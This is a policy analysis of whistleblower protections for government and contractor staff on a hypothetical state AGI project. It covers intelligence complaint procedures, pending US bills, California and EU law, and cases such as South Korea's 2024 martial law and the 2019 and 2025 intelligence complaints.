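If an AGI project borrowed staff from several departments, some would also file complaints in the wrong place. One of the seven recent complaints failed because the person's employer was not part of the intelligence community. The office referred the matter to the Defense Department's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies. The project could avoid such delays by telling each employee on arrival which inspector general to use.

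### Special access programmes

A special access programme is a classified programme that is open only to named people and has tighter restrictions than ordinary classified work. An AGI project would be an obvious candidate for this status, because a foreign spy who copied its models could use them immediately.

The defence secretary normally reports on these programmes to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. Under section 119 of title 10, he can leave information out if he decides that including it would harm national security, but he must still give it to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee, eight legislators in all. A similar rule covers the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons.

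An urgent concern complaint, however, goes to the intelligence committees. The engineer's complaint could therefore reach legislators who have never heard of the programme but not the eight who know about it, because they sit on other committees. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a related problem in space policy, where "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programmes hinder oversight.

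If the president used the project's AI for covert action abroad, he could in extraordinary circumstances tell only a different group of eight members of Congress, made up of the party leaders in both chambers and the leaders of the two intelligence committees.

Eight legislators can still do a lot, since a committee chair can summon officials and threaten a budget. But half of them belong to the minority party in their chamber and usually cannot call a hearing on their own. The eight may also be unable to show the evidence to an outside AI expert, so their help in judging whether a model was dangerous would come mainly from the people who built it.

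### One complaint, day by day

The following timeline assumes that the engineer works for an intelligence agency, files her complaint three days after receiving the order, and meets no obstruction. The right-hand column shows what the director could do if a colleague agreed to help him.

| Day | The complaint | The project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The director gives the order | A colleague connects an existing model to the messages |
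| 3 | She files and confirms that she will report to Congress | The model has searched the messages for three days |
| 17 | The inspector general finds the complaint credible | Engineers have had time to retrain the model for the task several times |
| 24 | The committees receive it | The director has had the results for weeks |

A full training run for a leading model has typically taken weeks or months, so Congress might hear about a dangerous run before it finished. But adapting a finished model can take hours or days, and giving someone access to it takes minutes. The procedure is far too slow to prevent the most likely kinds of misuse, though it could still expose and end them.

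If the inspector general rejected her complaint on day 17, the office would have to tell her by day 20. She could send her notice to the director of national intelligence the next day, but would then have to wait for instructions, which have no deadline. Real cases can take much longer than the statute's timetable. According to Whistleblower Aid (2026), one of its clients complained in mid-April 2025, and its lawyers were still contesting the handling of that complaint the following February.

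Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency measures allow far less time than three weeks. She points to State Department exercises that aim to deliver urgent intelligence cables in under ten minutes, and suggests similar drills for dangerous AI capabilities. Under her plan, an employee who halted a training run would have to justify the decision within the hour.

Early access to new models makes the delay more serious. Forethought notes that a recent executive order gives parts of the government access to leading models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If an official misused a model on the first day and an engineer complained at once, the committees would receive the complaint with about nine of the 30 days left.

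If Congress shortened the deadlines, the inspector general would have even less time to gather evidence, and 14 days was already too short in one recent case. It would be better to freeze the disputed use and preserve the logs as soon as a complaint arrives, then give the inspector general the full two weeks to assess the complaint. The statute does not provide for such a freeze.

### Leaks and foreign recruiters

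Security officials have good reason to want few reporting routes. Every office that receives complaints holds sensitive documents, and somebody there could leak them or be deceived by a foreign spy. A complaint about an AGI project might explain how its access controls work or where managers have switched off the logs, which would help anyone trying to steal the models. Foreign intelligence services also look for unhappy employees. A foreign intelligence officer posing as a sympathetic lawyer could persuade an engineer that the law would protect her if she handed over secrets.

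The usual reply is that staff are less likely to leak secrets when they trust the official channels. DeVine writes that staff who expect confidentiality and fair treatment are arguably more likely to use a process designed to protect classified information. Staff who don't trust the process may stay silent or go outside it. This is plausible, but he offers no figures on leaks before and after Congress strengthened whistleblower protections.

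The objection is strongest against proposals to let staff talk to many more people, such as all 535 members of Congress, and weak against letting inspectors general send complaints straight to the intelligence committees. Those committees already receive credible complaints, so the only change in who reads them would be that the agency head no longer sees them first. An agency head could argue that he needs to remove details that would endanger a source, but the inspector general's staff handle such material every day and could do that themselves.

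Foreign recruiters may approach staff by offering to pass on a complaint, which is a reason to make the official route better known. If every employee has met the inspector general's staff in person, a stranger who makes such an offer will look more suspicious.

Staff may find it hard to trust the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, because that office also helps manage leak investigations. A 2017 directive requires intelligence agencies to notify the office within seven business days of opening an inquiry into a suspected leak. An engineer who is unsure whether she copied a document properly may hesitate to take it to the office, even though the law lets her disclose classified information there. An AGI project could give her a cleared adviser who has no role in leak inquiries and can check her complaint before she files it.

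### Attempts at reform in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed letting staff take urgent concerns directly to Congress without going through agency heads, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The bill would have required an agency that took away a whistleblower's clearance to justify the decision by clear and convincing evidence. It would also have removed the cap on compensation and forbidden managers to order psychiatric examinations as a reprisal. Staff could have sued if someone exposed their identity to punish them.

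Congress passed that year's intelligence act in December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), but the direct route did not become law. Under section 3033, complaints still go through the director of national intelligence, according to PolicyRisk's copy, last updated in April 2026.

The committee's next bill, reported in August 2026, is more modest. It would give inspectors general seven days to provide security instructions to a whistleblower who wants to contact the committees. In the timeline above, an engineer whose complaint failed on day 17 could then reach Congress around day 28 instead of waiting indefinitely. The bill would also require agency lawyers to tell the committees whenever they refer an employee for prosecution, which could help expose a reprisal disguised as a leak case.

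Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, welcomed the deadline but noted that whistleblowers would still have to submit the details of their complaints to the directors they might fear. His amendment to restore protections from earlier bills failed nine to eight along party lines. The full Senate still had to pass the bill and agree on a text with the House. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) had approved its own version in July.

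One of the bill's AI provisions might also help whistleblowers, although that is not its purpose. It would require the director of national intelligence to tell the committees about any novel use of AI before intelligence agencies deployed it. If he deliberately left the search of candidates' messages out of his report, the engineer could complain that he had withheld an important fact from Congress, without having to prove that the search itself was illegal.

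## What protects contractors and company employees on the project?

Engineers who work for a contractor are allowed to report wrongdoing on a government project, and they can sue a company that punishes them for it unless the project is intelligence work. But federal law gives them no general right to refuse an unlawful order, and an official who revokes their security clearances can end their work on a secret project even if their employer wants to keep them. In late 2026, Congress was considering several bills to address these gaps. Any that have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

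The gaps matter because a government in a hurry would probably sign contracts with AI companies and leave the engineers who can build frontier AI on the companies' payrolls. Hiring those engineers directly would be expensive. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, far more than the civil service can offer.

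### What an engineer on a contract can do

Suppose a company runs the models for a federal AGI project. The project's director asks the company to connect a model to the private messages of opposition candidates, and the company assigns the job to one of its engineers.

Contractors and company employees on the project do not swear an oath to the Constitution. Their only formal promise to the government is to keep its secrets, under the nondisclosure agreement they sign before seeing classified information. The civil service right to refuse does not cover them, because they are not federal employees.

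State law may help. California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, forbids employers to punish workers for refusing to take part in breaking a state or federal law or regulation. But state employment laws often do not apply on military bases and other land under exclusive federal control. If the project moved workers to such a site to protect the models from spies, they could lose that right without anyone intending it.

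She has more protection if she reports the order. Two federal statutes bar a company from dismissing or demoting an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is an abuse of authority, lawbreaking related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 4701 of title 10 covers staff of Defense Department and NASA contractors, and section 4712 of title 41 covers staff of other agencies' contractors. She can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the official who oversees the contract, or a manager in her company who is responsible for investigating misconduct.

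If the company fires her anyway, she can complain to the agency's inspector general. She can sue the company in federal court, before a jury, if the agency head rejects her claim or 210 days pass without a decision. This gives her easier access to a court than civil servants or intelligence staff have. Staff of state universities, which help to run some national laboratories, may be worse off. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing* warns that courts have limited enforcement against state employers that have not explicitly given up their immunity from lawsuits.

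These statutes work best when a company is cheating the government. If the engineer reports that her employer faked a safety test, the agency is the victim and has a strong reason to help her. In the case of the candidates' messages, the wrongdoer is the agency, which is the company's customer. The company may fear losing the contract if it keeps her, and the agency head who first rules on her complaint may be the person who wanted the messages searched.

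The statutes forbid a company to punish a whistleblower at an official's request, unless the request is an order that the official has authority to give and that leaves the company no choice. A director who can order the company to remove someone from the project could try to use this exception.

### Intelligence contractors

Neither statute covers the intelligence agencies. In *Scope of subpart*, the Pentagon's purchasing rules exclude a disclosure by an intelligence contractor's employee if it relates to an intelligence activity or if she learned of the matter while working on the intelligence contract. An engineer whose company serves both the Energy Department and the NSA could therefore rely on the contractor law for what she saw on the Energy Department contract, but not for what she saw on the NSA contract.

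An engineer who moved from an Energy Department contract to an NSA one would still have some protection, but she would give up her right to a jury and get an internal review instead. Employees of intelligence contractors may use the urgent concern procedure, and Congress passed a law in January 2018 to address gaps in their protection from reprisal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019). Section 3234 of title 50, in FindLaw's copy, now covers employees of contractors and subcontractors.

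A bipartisan bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, would change this. The Senate passed it without objection on 21 May 2026. The text, in congress.wiki's *Senate Floor* (2026), deletes the intelligence exclusions from both contractor statutes. It clumsily lists intelligence agencies as examples of contractors, when the aim is presumably to cover the people who work for them, but deleting the exclusions should have that effect anyway.

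The bill would also close the loophole for reprisals that officials order, by stating that no executive branch official has authority to request one. It would give contractors' staff a right to refuse an order to violate "a law, rule, or regulation related to any contract". However, "related to any contract" might cover only the rules on how contractors do their work. The engineer would then need to find a breach of a security or privacy rule that applies to the contract, as the illegality of spying on candidates might not be enough by itself. As in the civil service version, the wording does not protect someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that an order is unlawful.

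The House passed its own version by voice vote on 20 July, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) contains the same right to refuse but leaves the intelligence exclusions in place. The chambers have to settle this difference before the bill can go to the president, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*.

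On 30 November the House approved the Senate's bill by voice vote, but an objection that too few members were present postponed the result until a recorded vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). A search found no record of that vote by 5 December. The schedule in Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) listed the bill "as amended", so the House may have restored the intelligence exclusions, whose removal is the most important part of the bill for an AGI project.

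### When Congress asks the company for evidence

The company holds many of the records that an engineer would need to support her report. On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that makes it harder for Congress to get them. Contractors must tell the White House when Congress asks them for information and must follow the White House's instructions on what to withhold (Will, 2026, *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*). If a company disobeys, agencies can cancel its contracts or bar it from future work.

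The order's stated purpose is to let officials share sensitive matters with contractors without fear that Congress will obtain them. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional". She pointed out that whistleblower law does not protect a company from losing its contract for complying with a congressional request.

The order, as Will describes it, covers requests to contractors and does not repeal the engineer's right to go to Congress herself. But if a committee asked her employer for the access logs, the White House would learn of the inquiry and could tell the company to withhold them. The contractor bill might give the company an argument for handing them over, because both versions count contractors themselves as "protected individuals". That argument is untested, and remedies such as reinstatement fit people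 better than companies.

### Losing a clearance

*Greene v. McElroy* (1959) shows what losing a clearance can do to a contractor's employee. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, earned about $18,000 a year as general manager of a company that built equipment for the Navy. The government revoked his clearance in 1953 over alleged communist associations. His company let him go, no other aviation firm would hire him, and he became an architectural draftsman at $4,400 a year. The Supreme Court ruled for him because neither Congress nor the president had authorised a procedure in which he could not confront his accusers. President Dwight Eisenhower responded by giving contractors' staff a right to a hearing, though agency heads can dispense with it on national security grounds.

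The later case of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) limited outside review of clearance decisions. Thomas Egan worked at a submarine refit base. The Navy denied him a clearance over criminal convictions and past drinking problems, then dismissed him because his job required one. By five votes to three, the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not its decision to deny the clearance. The majority reasoned that predicting who might leak secrets is a judgement for the executive branch, and that nobody has a "right" to a clearance.

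Egan was a civil servant, but courts have applied the same reasoning to contractors' staff. A jury could decide that the engineer's company fired her for reporting the director, but it could not restore her clearance. The company could also say truthfully that it had to remove her because she could no longer enter the building. The statute against retaliatory revocations has covered contractors' staff since 2018, but an agency head would make the final decision on her claim, as with government staff.

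The director of a special access programme may be able to remove a contractor or company employee without revoking her clearance. He can decide that she no longer needs to know about the programme and take her name off the access list, and she may have few ways to appeal.

AI engineers would have one advantage over Greene, as long as companies still do frontier research outside the project. An engineer who lost her clearance in 2026 could return to commercial work, possibly for higher pay. That would make her braver than an intelligence contractor whose whole career depends on a clearance. If the government absorbed all the leading laboratories, she would lose this alternative and be in a position much closer to Greene's.

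Congress could reduce the pressure by requiring the companies to keep paying anyone whose clearance is under review after they make a protected report. This would cost little on a project of this size, and the government could still withhold secrets from anyone it doesn't trust.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. It followed a dispute in 2024 over OpenAI's threat to take vested shares from departing staff who would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. After that dispute, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter arguing that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

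The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report a security lapse that might let a foreign state or someone else steal the technology. An engineer whose director had switched off the access logs might find this last category the easiest to use. She could argue that a thief would now leave no trace, and she would not have to prove what the director was doing.

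An employee could report to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. She would be protected even if she was mistaken, as long as her belief was reasonable. If the company punished her, she would only have to show that her report contributed to its decision. She could win reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages, and would normally have six years to bring a claim. The company could not use a contract to make her waive these rights, or hold her to an arbitration agreement made before the dispute.

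The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, views the bill favourably. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a company whose tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds weak safeguards, misstates the test results in public and releases the model. It is unclear whether any of this is illegal, so an employee who told the government might have no protection today. The bill would protect them. Bullock and Arnold also argue that the bill places almost no burden on companies, since they only have to refrain from retaliating. They acknowledge that it would probably not protect reports of very speculative harms or disclosures to the press.

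Gitau and his co-authors also support the bill but want changes. Their strongest criticism is of the words "appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee might have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, while the company could point to any response, however superficial, as a defence. The director of a state project could likewise defend a superficial response by citing the race with China.

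They also note that the bill does not protect someone who refuses an unlawful instruction, and they would add a right to refuse for anyone who reasonably believes an instruction is unlawful. Their wording is better than the contractor bill's, which protects the engineer only if the order really is unlawful. But it would still not cover lawful orders that are dangerous.

The bill may also leave outside evaluators unprotected, because they work for neither the AI company nor a firm it pays. AI companies often let independent organisations test a model before release, and the testers may see that a company has hidden a bad result. Few outsiders would have deep access to a state project's models, so the testers would be more valuable as witnesses.

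The bill's remedies may also be too small for the industry. By the authors' figures, shares make up 44 to 57% of typical pay for Anthropic engineers, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year at the median, and courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares. Staff on work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, and if the government ran the project, it would also decide whether they could stay. Most of these staff would not hold clearances, but they could work on the project's unclassified research and might have useful evidence from it.

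In August, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argued in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the bill was the strongest proposal so far, but that current proposals do not yet address all the pressures that keep AI staff quiet. They welcomed a June attempt by Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, to attach nearly identical text to the annual defence bill. They credited that version with extending protection to contractors, although the July analysis found that the original bill also covers independent contractors.

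They wrote that the whistleblower provisions in the Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, share the other proposals' strengths only "to an extent". None of these measures appears to have become law by early December 2026. Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, lists Grassley's bill and its House companion as still pending, and a search found no vote on the defence bill amendment and no sign that Congress had passed the draft act.

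### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI company staff who report dangers. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, so an engineer who maintains databases would probably not qualify. A danger counts only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Searching candidates' messages would fall far short of that threshold, however much it damaged an election. Sayidali and her co-authors prefer the federal bill's lower threshold.

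SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". An employee worried about a government project might therefore have to show that the project was acting unlawfully, which laws protecting reports of danger are supposed to make unnecessary.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and the EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act. In some cases the directive also protects people who go public, for example when the danger is imminent. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive does not override national rules on classified information. Staff would therefore lose most of these protections if a European government ran its AGI project as a defence programme.

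### Customer, director or owner

These laws depend on who the employer is, so the protection changes as the government takes more control.

If the government is only a customer, the engineer remains an ordinary company employee, and most of the protections apply. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would add reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Those reports could give officials more information about what they are buying, but the bill would not help an engineer whose complaint is about the officials.

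If the government directs the company's work, the engineer's legal employer no longer makes the important decisions. Grassley's bill would let her act against the company, which may only have done what the director wanted. To help evaluators, Gitau and his colleagues would widen the definition of "employer" to include any entity that can influence someone's work under a written contract. As worded, this could also cover a government agency, but courts normally award damages against the United States only if Congress has clearly agreed to it, so the bill would have to name federal agencies.

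If the government owns the project and hires the staff directly, they become federal employees and must rely on civil service or intelligence rules for protection instead. Buying shares in a company does not make its engineers federal employees, because they would still work for a private employer.

| Measure | Government as customer | Government as director | Government as owner and employer |
|---|---|---|---|
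| Current contractor statutes | Apply outside intelligence work | Apply, but officials may be able to order a reprisal | Cover only outside companies' staff |
| Contractor bill, Senate version | Would add intelligence work and a right to refuse | Would forbid officials to request a reprisal | Would cover only outside companies' staff |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Would apply | Would bind the company but probably not the official | Would probably not help agency staff |
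| SB 53 | Covers some safety staff | Covers few complaints about the government's own conduct | Does not bind a federal agency |
| EU rules | Cover most civilian AI | Exclude purely military and national security systems | Exclude purely military and national security systems |

None of these measures creates a new right to disclose classified information. Even where a law protects reports to any member of Congress or any regulator, an engineer who gave secrets to someone without authority to receive them could face prosecution. She would have to take her report to an inspector general with the right clearance or leave out the classified details, which might make the report too vague to act on.

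A government takeover would be particularly risky for staff because their legal rights could change overnight. An engineer might report a danger as a company employee, become a federal employee the following week and lose her new job a month later. The company did not fire her, and the agency could argue that she made no report while working for it. Congress could prevent this by treating a report made before the takeover as if she had made it to the new employer.

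## How have these protections held up when leaders resisted them?

Leaders who resisted these protections have usually been able to delay, punish or ignore the staff who opposed them, even where the law favoured the staff. The clearest success came in South Korea in December 2024, when soldiers stalled long enough for parliament to cancel martial law. In the United States, a whistleblower complaint about President Trump reached Congress in 2019, but Trump later fired the inspector general who had pushed it forward. In both cases an elected legislature had the power to act and was willing to use it.

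### Soldiers who stalled in South Korea

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea. A military decree then banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members demand it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of the 300 members could reach the chamber and vote before soldiers stopped them.

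Few officers openly refused, but several were slow. The Capital Defense Command controls the airspace over central Seoul, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang, its operations chief, held up the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would tell him what the flights were for. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, of the same command, later testified that his general had told him to send men inside and bring the legislators out. Cho told the reinforcements to stop before the bridge to the Assembly. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and pull out the people inside, but Kwak did not do so.

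Some of the night's orders were closer to what an AGI engineer might face. The Defense Counterintelligence Command sent teams to seize servers from the National Election Commission. The command's lawyers objected, and the teams waited outside or along the way instead of taking them. Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the intelligence service, testified that the counterintelligence commander had read him a list of politicians to track down. Hong did not help, told legislators about the list and lost his job within days.

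At about one in the morning, two and a half hours after Yoon declared martial law, 190 legislators voted unanimously to end it. The soldiers who had broken in through the windows withdrew, and Yoon complied with the vote before dawn.

The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025 by eight votes to none, credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. If the helicopters had landed forty minutes earlier, the special forces would have found far fewer legislators inside. It's hard to say how much of the delay came from the officers, because protesters outside and parliamentary aides behind piles of furniture also slowed the soldiers. Stalling alone would probably only have postponed the outcome, since Yoon could have looked for more willing commanders in the morning, but the legislators' vote to lift martial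 law gave reluctant officers a lawful reason to go home.

The law gave these officers little protection. South Korea's Military Criminal Act punishes soldiers who disobey a "legitimate" order, so an officer who refuses an unlawful one has a defence but may have to wait for a court to accept it. In August 2023, Colonel Park Jung-hun, a marine investigator, sent the police his findings on a young marine's death, against orders. A military court did not acquit him of insubordination until January 2025.

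At his own trial, Yoon denied that he had told anyone to drag legislators out. In February 2026 a Seoul court found that he had sent troops to stop the Assembly from functioning, convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, got 30 years. The officers who stalled were therefore right about the law, but they had to act fourteen months before the court confirmed it.

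Prosecutors charged Kwak as well, even though he refused the final order, because he had already sent troops to the Assembly. An engineer who adapts a model to search candidates' messages and then refuses to run the search could be in a similar position.

### The 2019 complaint about a president

On 12 August 2019 a CIA officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election rival. Atkinson found the complaint urgent and credible, and two weeks later he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire had seven days to pass it to Congress. Instead, he asked the Justice Department whether he had to, and its lawyers told him he did not.

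Atkinson could not make Maguire send the complaint, so on 9 September he wrote to tell the House Intelligence Committee that it existed. The committee, which had a Democratic majority, issued a subpoena, and newspapers soon worked out what the complaint was about. On 25 September the White House handed it over, 44 days after the officer filed it. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

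The law forbade reprisals against the officer and required Atkinson to keep the officer's name secret, but Trump's supporters soon circulated a name online. Atkinson had no such protection, and Trump fired him in April 2020.

The dispute resumed in April 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released Atkinson's interview notes and closed-door testimony. Her office also sent the Justice Department at least one criminal referral about former intelligence employees, as Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas report in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump’s 2019 impeachment*. When asked which laws the former employees might have broken, Gabbard deferred to the department's lawyers.

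ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026) criticizes Atkinson for interviewing only four people, none of whom had first-hand knowledge of the call, and for never asking for the record of it. It also says that the whistleblower did not disclose an earlier contact with the committee's Democratic staff when Atkinson's investigators asked who else knew. The undisclosed contact is a fair criticism, because an inspector general needs to know about possible bias. The complaint about second-hand evidence is weaker, because Atkinson had only 14 days for his review and the record that the White House later published showed Trump asking for the investigation.

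Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the referral as apparent retaliation in *Warner Statement on Gabbard’s Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower* (2026). His House counterpart, Jim Himes, predicted that it would come to nothing but would discourage others from coming forward. The officer faced possible prosecution more than six years after filing a complaint that the inspector general had accepted. Anyone who reports an AGI project's director would also risk a later administration reopening the matter.

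### The complaint about the director of national intelligence

In 2025 an intelligence employee alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed, also for political purposes, to tell the Justice Department about a possible crime. One of the allegations was against Gabbard. The dates below come mainly from the complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid, who quote the inspector general's letters.

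| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The employee files a one-page complaint |
| 9 May | Gabbard places an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the inspector general's office; he still reports to her |
| 21 May | The employee completes the complaint with classified evidence |
| 6 June | The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, reports that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she cannot tell whether they are credible. The employee asks for instructions on contacting Congress |
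| 9 June | After new evidence, Johnson finds the first allegation not credible. Nobody tells the employee |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | The inspector general's office asks for the instructions at least once a month |
| 2 February 2026 | A new inspector general, Christopher Fox, delivers the complaint to eight congressional leaders |
| 24 February | The employee still has no instructions |

The complaint may well have been wrong. Fox would not have treated it as urgent himself and sent it on only out of respect for his predecessor's decision, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard*. The employee was still entitled to take it to the intelligence committees, but first needed security instructions from Gabbard, who was both the director of national intelligence and the subject of the complaint.

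Gabbard denied hiding the complaint. In the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*, she blames the delay on the employee, who she says included material so sensitive that the complaint had to stay in a safe. The employee's lawyers reply that the first version contained no such material and that the investigators asked for it later. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, Gabbard also wrote that she had known of the complaint in June but thought the matter was over. She said her acting general counsel had never told her she owed the employee instructions, according to Fox's letter. The inspector general's office kept reminding the general counsel's office for months, which makes an oversight by the lawyer less likely, though still possible.

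When the employee's lawyers offered to brief Congress without Gabbard's instructions, her office warned that they or the employee might face criminal charges if they revealed classified material, according to Newsday. The warning was partly reasonable because the material was very sensitive. But it also meant that the employee could be prosecuted for proceeding without instructions that Gabbard had not provided.

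Delivering the complaint to Congress achieved little. Nextgov reports in *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026) that the eight leaders saw a heavily redacted copy and could neither keep it nor take notes. They asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, but Gabbard's office withheld it, citing executive privilege, which normally protects a president's talks with senior advisers. Warner and Himes called this unprecedented in a letter that Warner's office published as *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). The Republican chairs of both intelligence committees backed Gabbard, which made further investigation unlikely.

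The employee used much the same procedure as the CIA officer in 2019. The officer's complaint reached a House committee whose majority opposed the president, while the employee's reached committees led by the president's own party. The facts also differed, and Atkinson had found the officer's complaint credible. But even if the allegations against Gabbard were true, a reader could not have confirmed them from the redacted copy.

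### The removal of inspectors general

Trump's dismissal of inspectors general, including Atkinson, in 2020 led Congress to tighten the rules on removing them. A 2022 law requires presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice and substantive reasons before removing one (The Washington Times, 2025).

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump removed 17 inspectors general in short emails citing "changing priorities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. They included Robert Storch at the Defense Department and the Energy Department's inspector general. Those two departments are among the most likely to house an AGI project.

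Storch and seven others sued. That September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because losing the chance to do their jobs for 30 days was not "irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). She called the breach "obvious" but said that if they returned, Trump could fire them again after giving a month's notice and his reasons (FEDmanager, *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* still lists the case as ongoing.

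A 30-day notice rule helps only if legislators use that time to object. If Trump had obeyed the rule, Congress could have held hearings or threatened his budget, but it could not have vetoed the dismissals. The ruling also came eight months after the dismissal emails, when other people were already running the offices.

Trump has since filled several of the posts with his own nominees. Fox took over the intelligence community's office. Cheryl Mason, who became the inspector general for Veterans Affairs in 2025, had advised the secretary she was now supposed to watch. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, took the post at the Labor Department. An engineer with evidence against the president would have reason to wonder whether the inspector general would bury it. Political ties don't prove that one will, though, and Fox did send Congress a complaint he thought weak.

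According to Newhouse's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026), Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026, and his administration had put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates their work. In February 2025 he also fired Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which handles civil servants' reprisal claims. Courts briefly reinstated Dellinger, but he dropped his case after an appeals court let the dismissal take effect.

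### How often reprisal claims succeed

Few retaliation claims by security agency staff succeed, according to official figures. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2015 on 62 retaliation complaints from FBI staff that the Justice Department had closed over five years. The department ordered a remedy in three cases, or about 5%. The slowest case took more than ten years.

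At least 17 of the FBI complaints failed partly because the employee had reported to a supervisor or manager who was not on the list of approved recipients. Congress has since added supervisors to that list. Only one of the intelligence inspector general's six recent investigations upheld any part of a claim, but six cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

Some employees file weak claims to fight a deserved dismissal, and some agencies settle strong claims before anyone rules on them, so a low success rate does not show that agencies punish whistleblowers with impunity. The rate also leaves out employees who suffered a reprisal and never complained, and those whose managers would have punished them if the law had not deterred it.

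Enforcement of these protections has sometimes been slow. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection*, published in September 2026, recommends that the Department of Homeland Security resolve retaliation complaints on time. The Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to issue final decisions from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of cases piled up. Presidents nominate the board's members, so a president who wants to weaken these protections can leave its seats empty.

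### Scientists on the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's scientists had no inspector general and no whistleblower law. They could write to their superiors, or they could leave.

James Franck, a German physicist at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, had joined on condition that he could put his views to a senior decision-maker before anyone used the bomb. In June 1945 he and six colleagues wrote the Franck Report. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make other countries distrust the United States, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and had to leave it with an aide. Days later, a panel of four senior project scientists advised that they saw no demonstration likely to end the war.

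Unlike most of his colleagues, Franck had a personal promise that he would be heard, but the promise did not require anyone to answer him. The government did consider his proposal for a demonstration, at least in outline. A serious argument against it was that a failed demonstration might have encouraged Japan to fight on.

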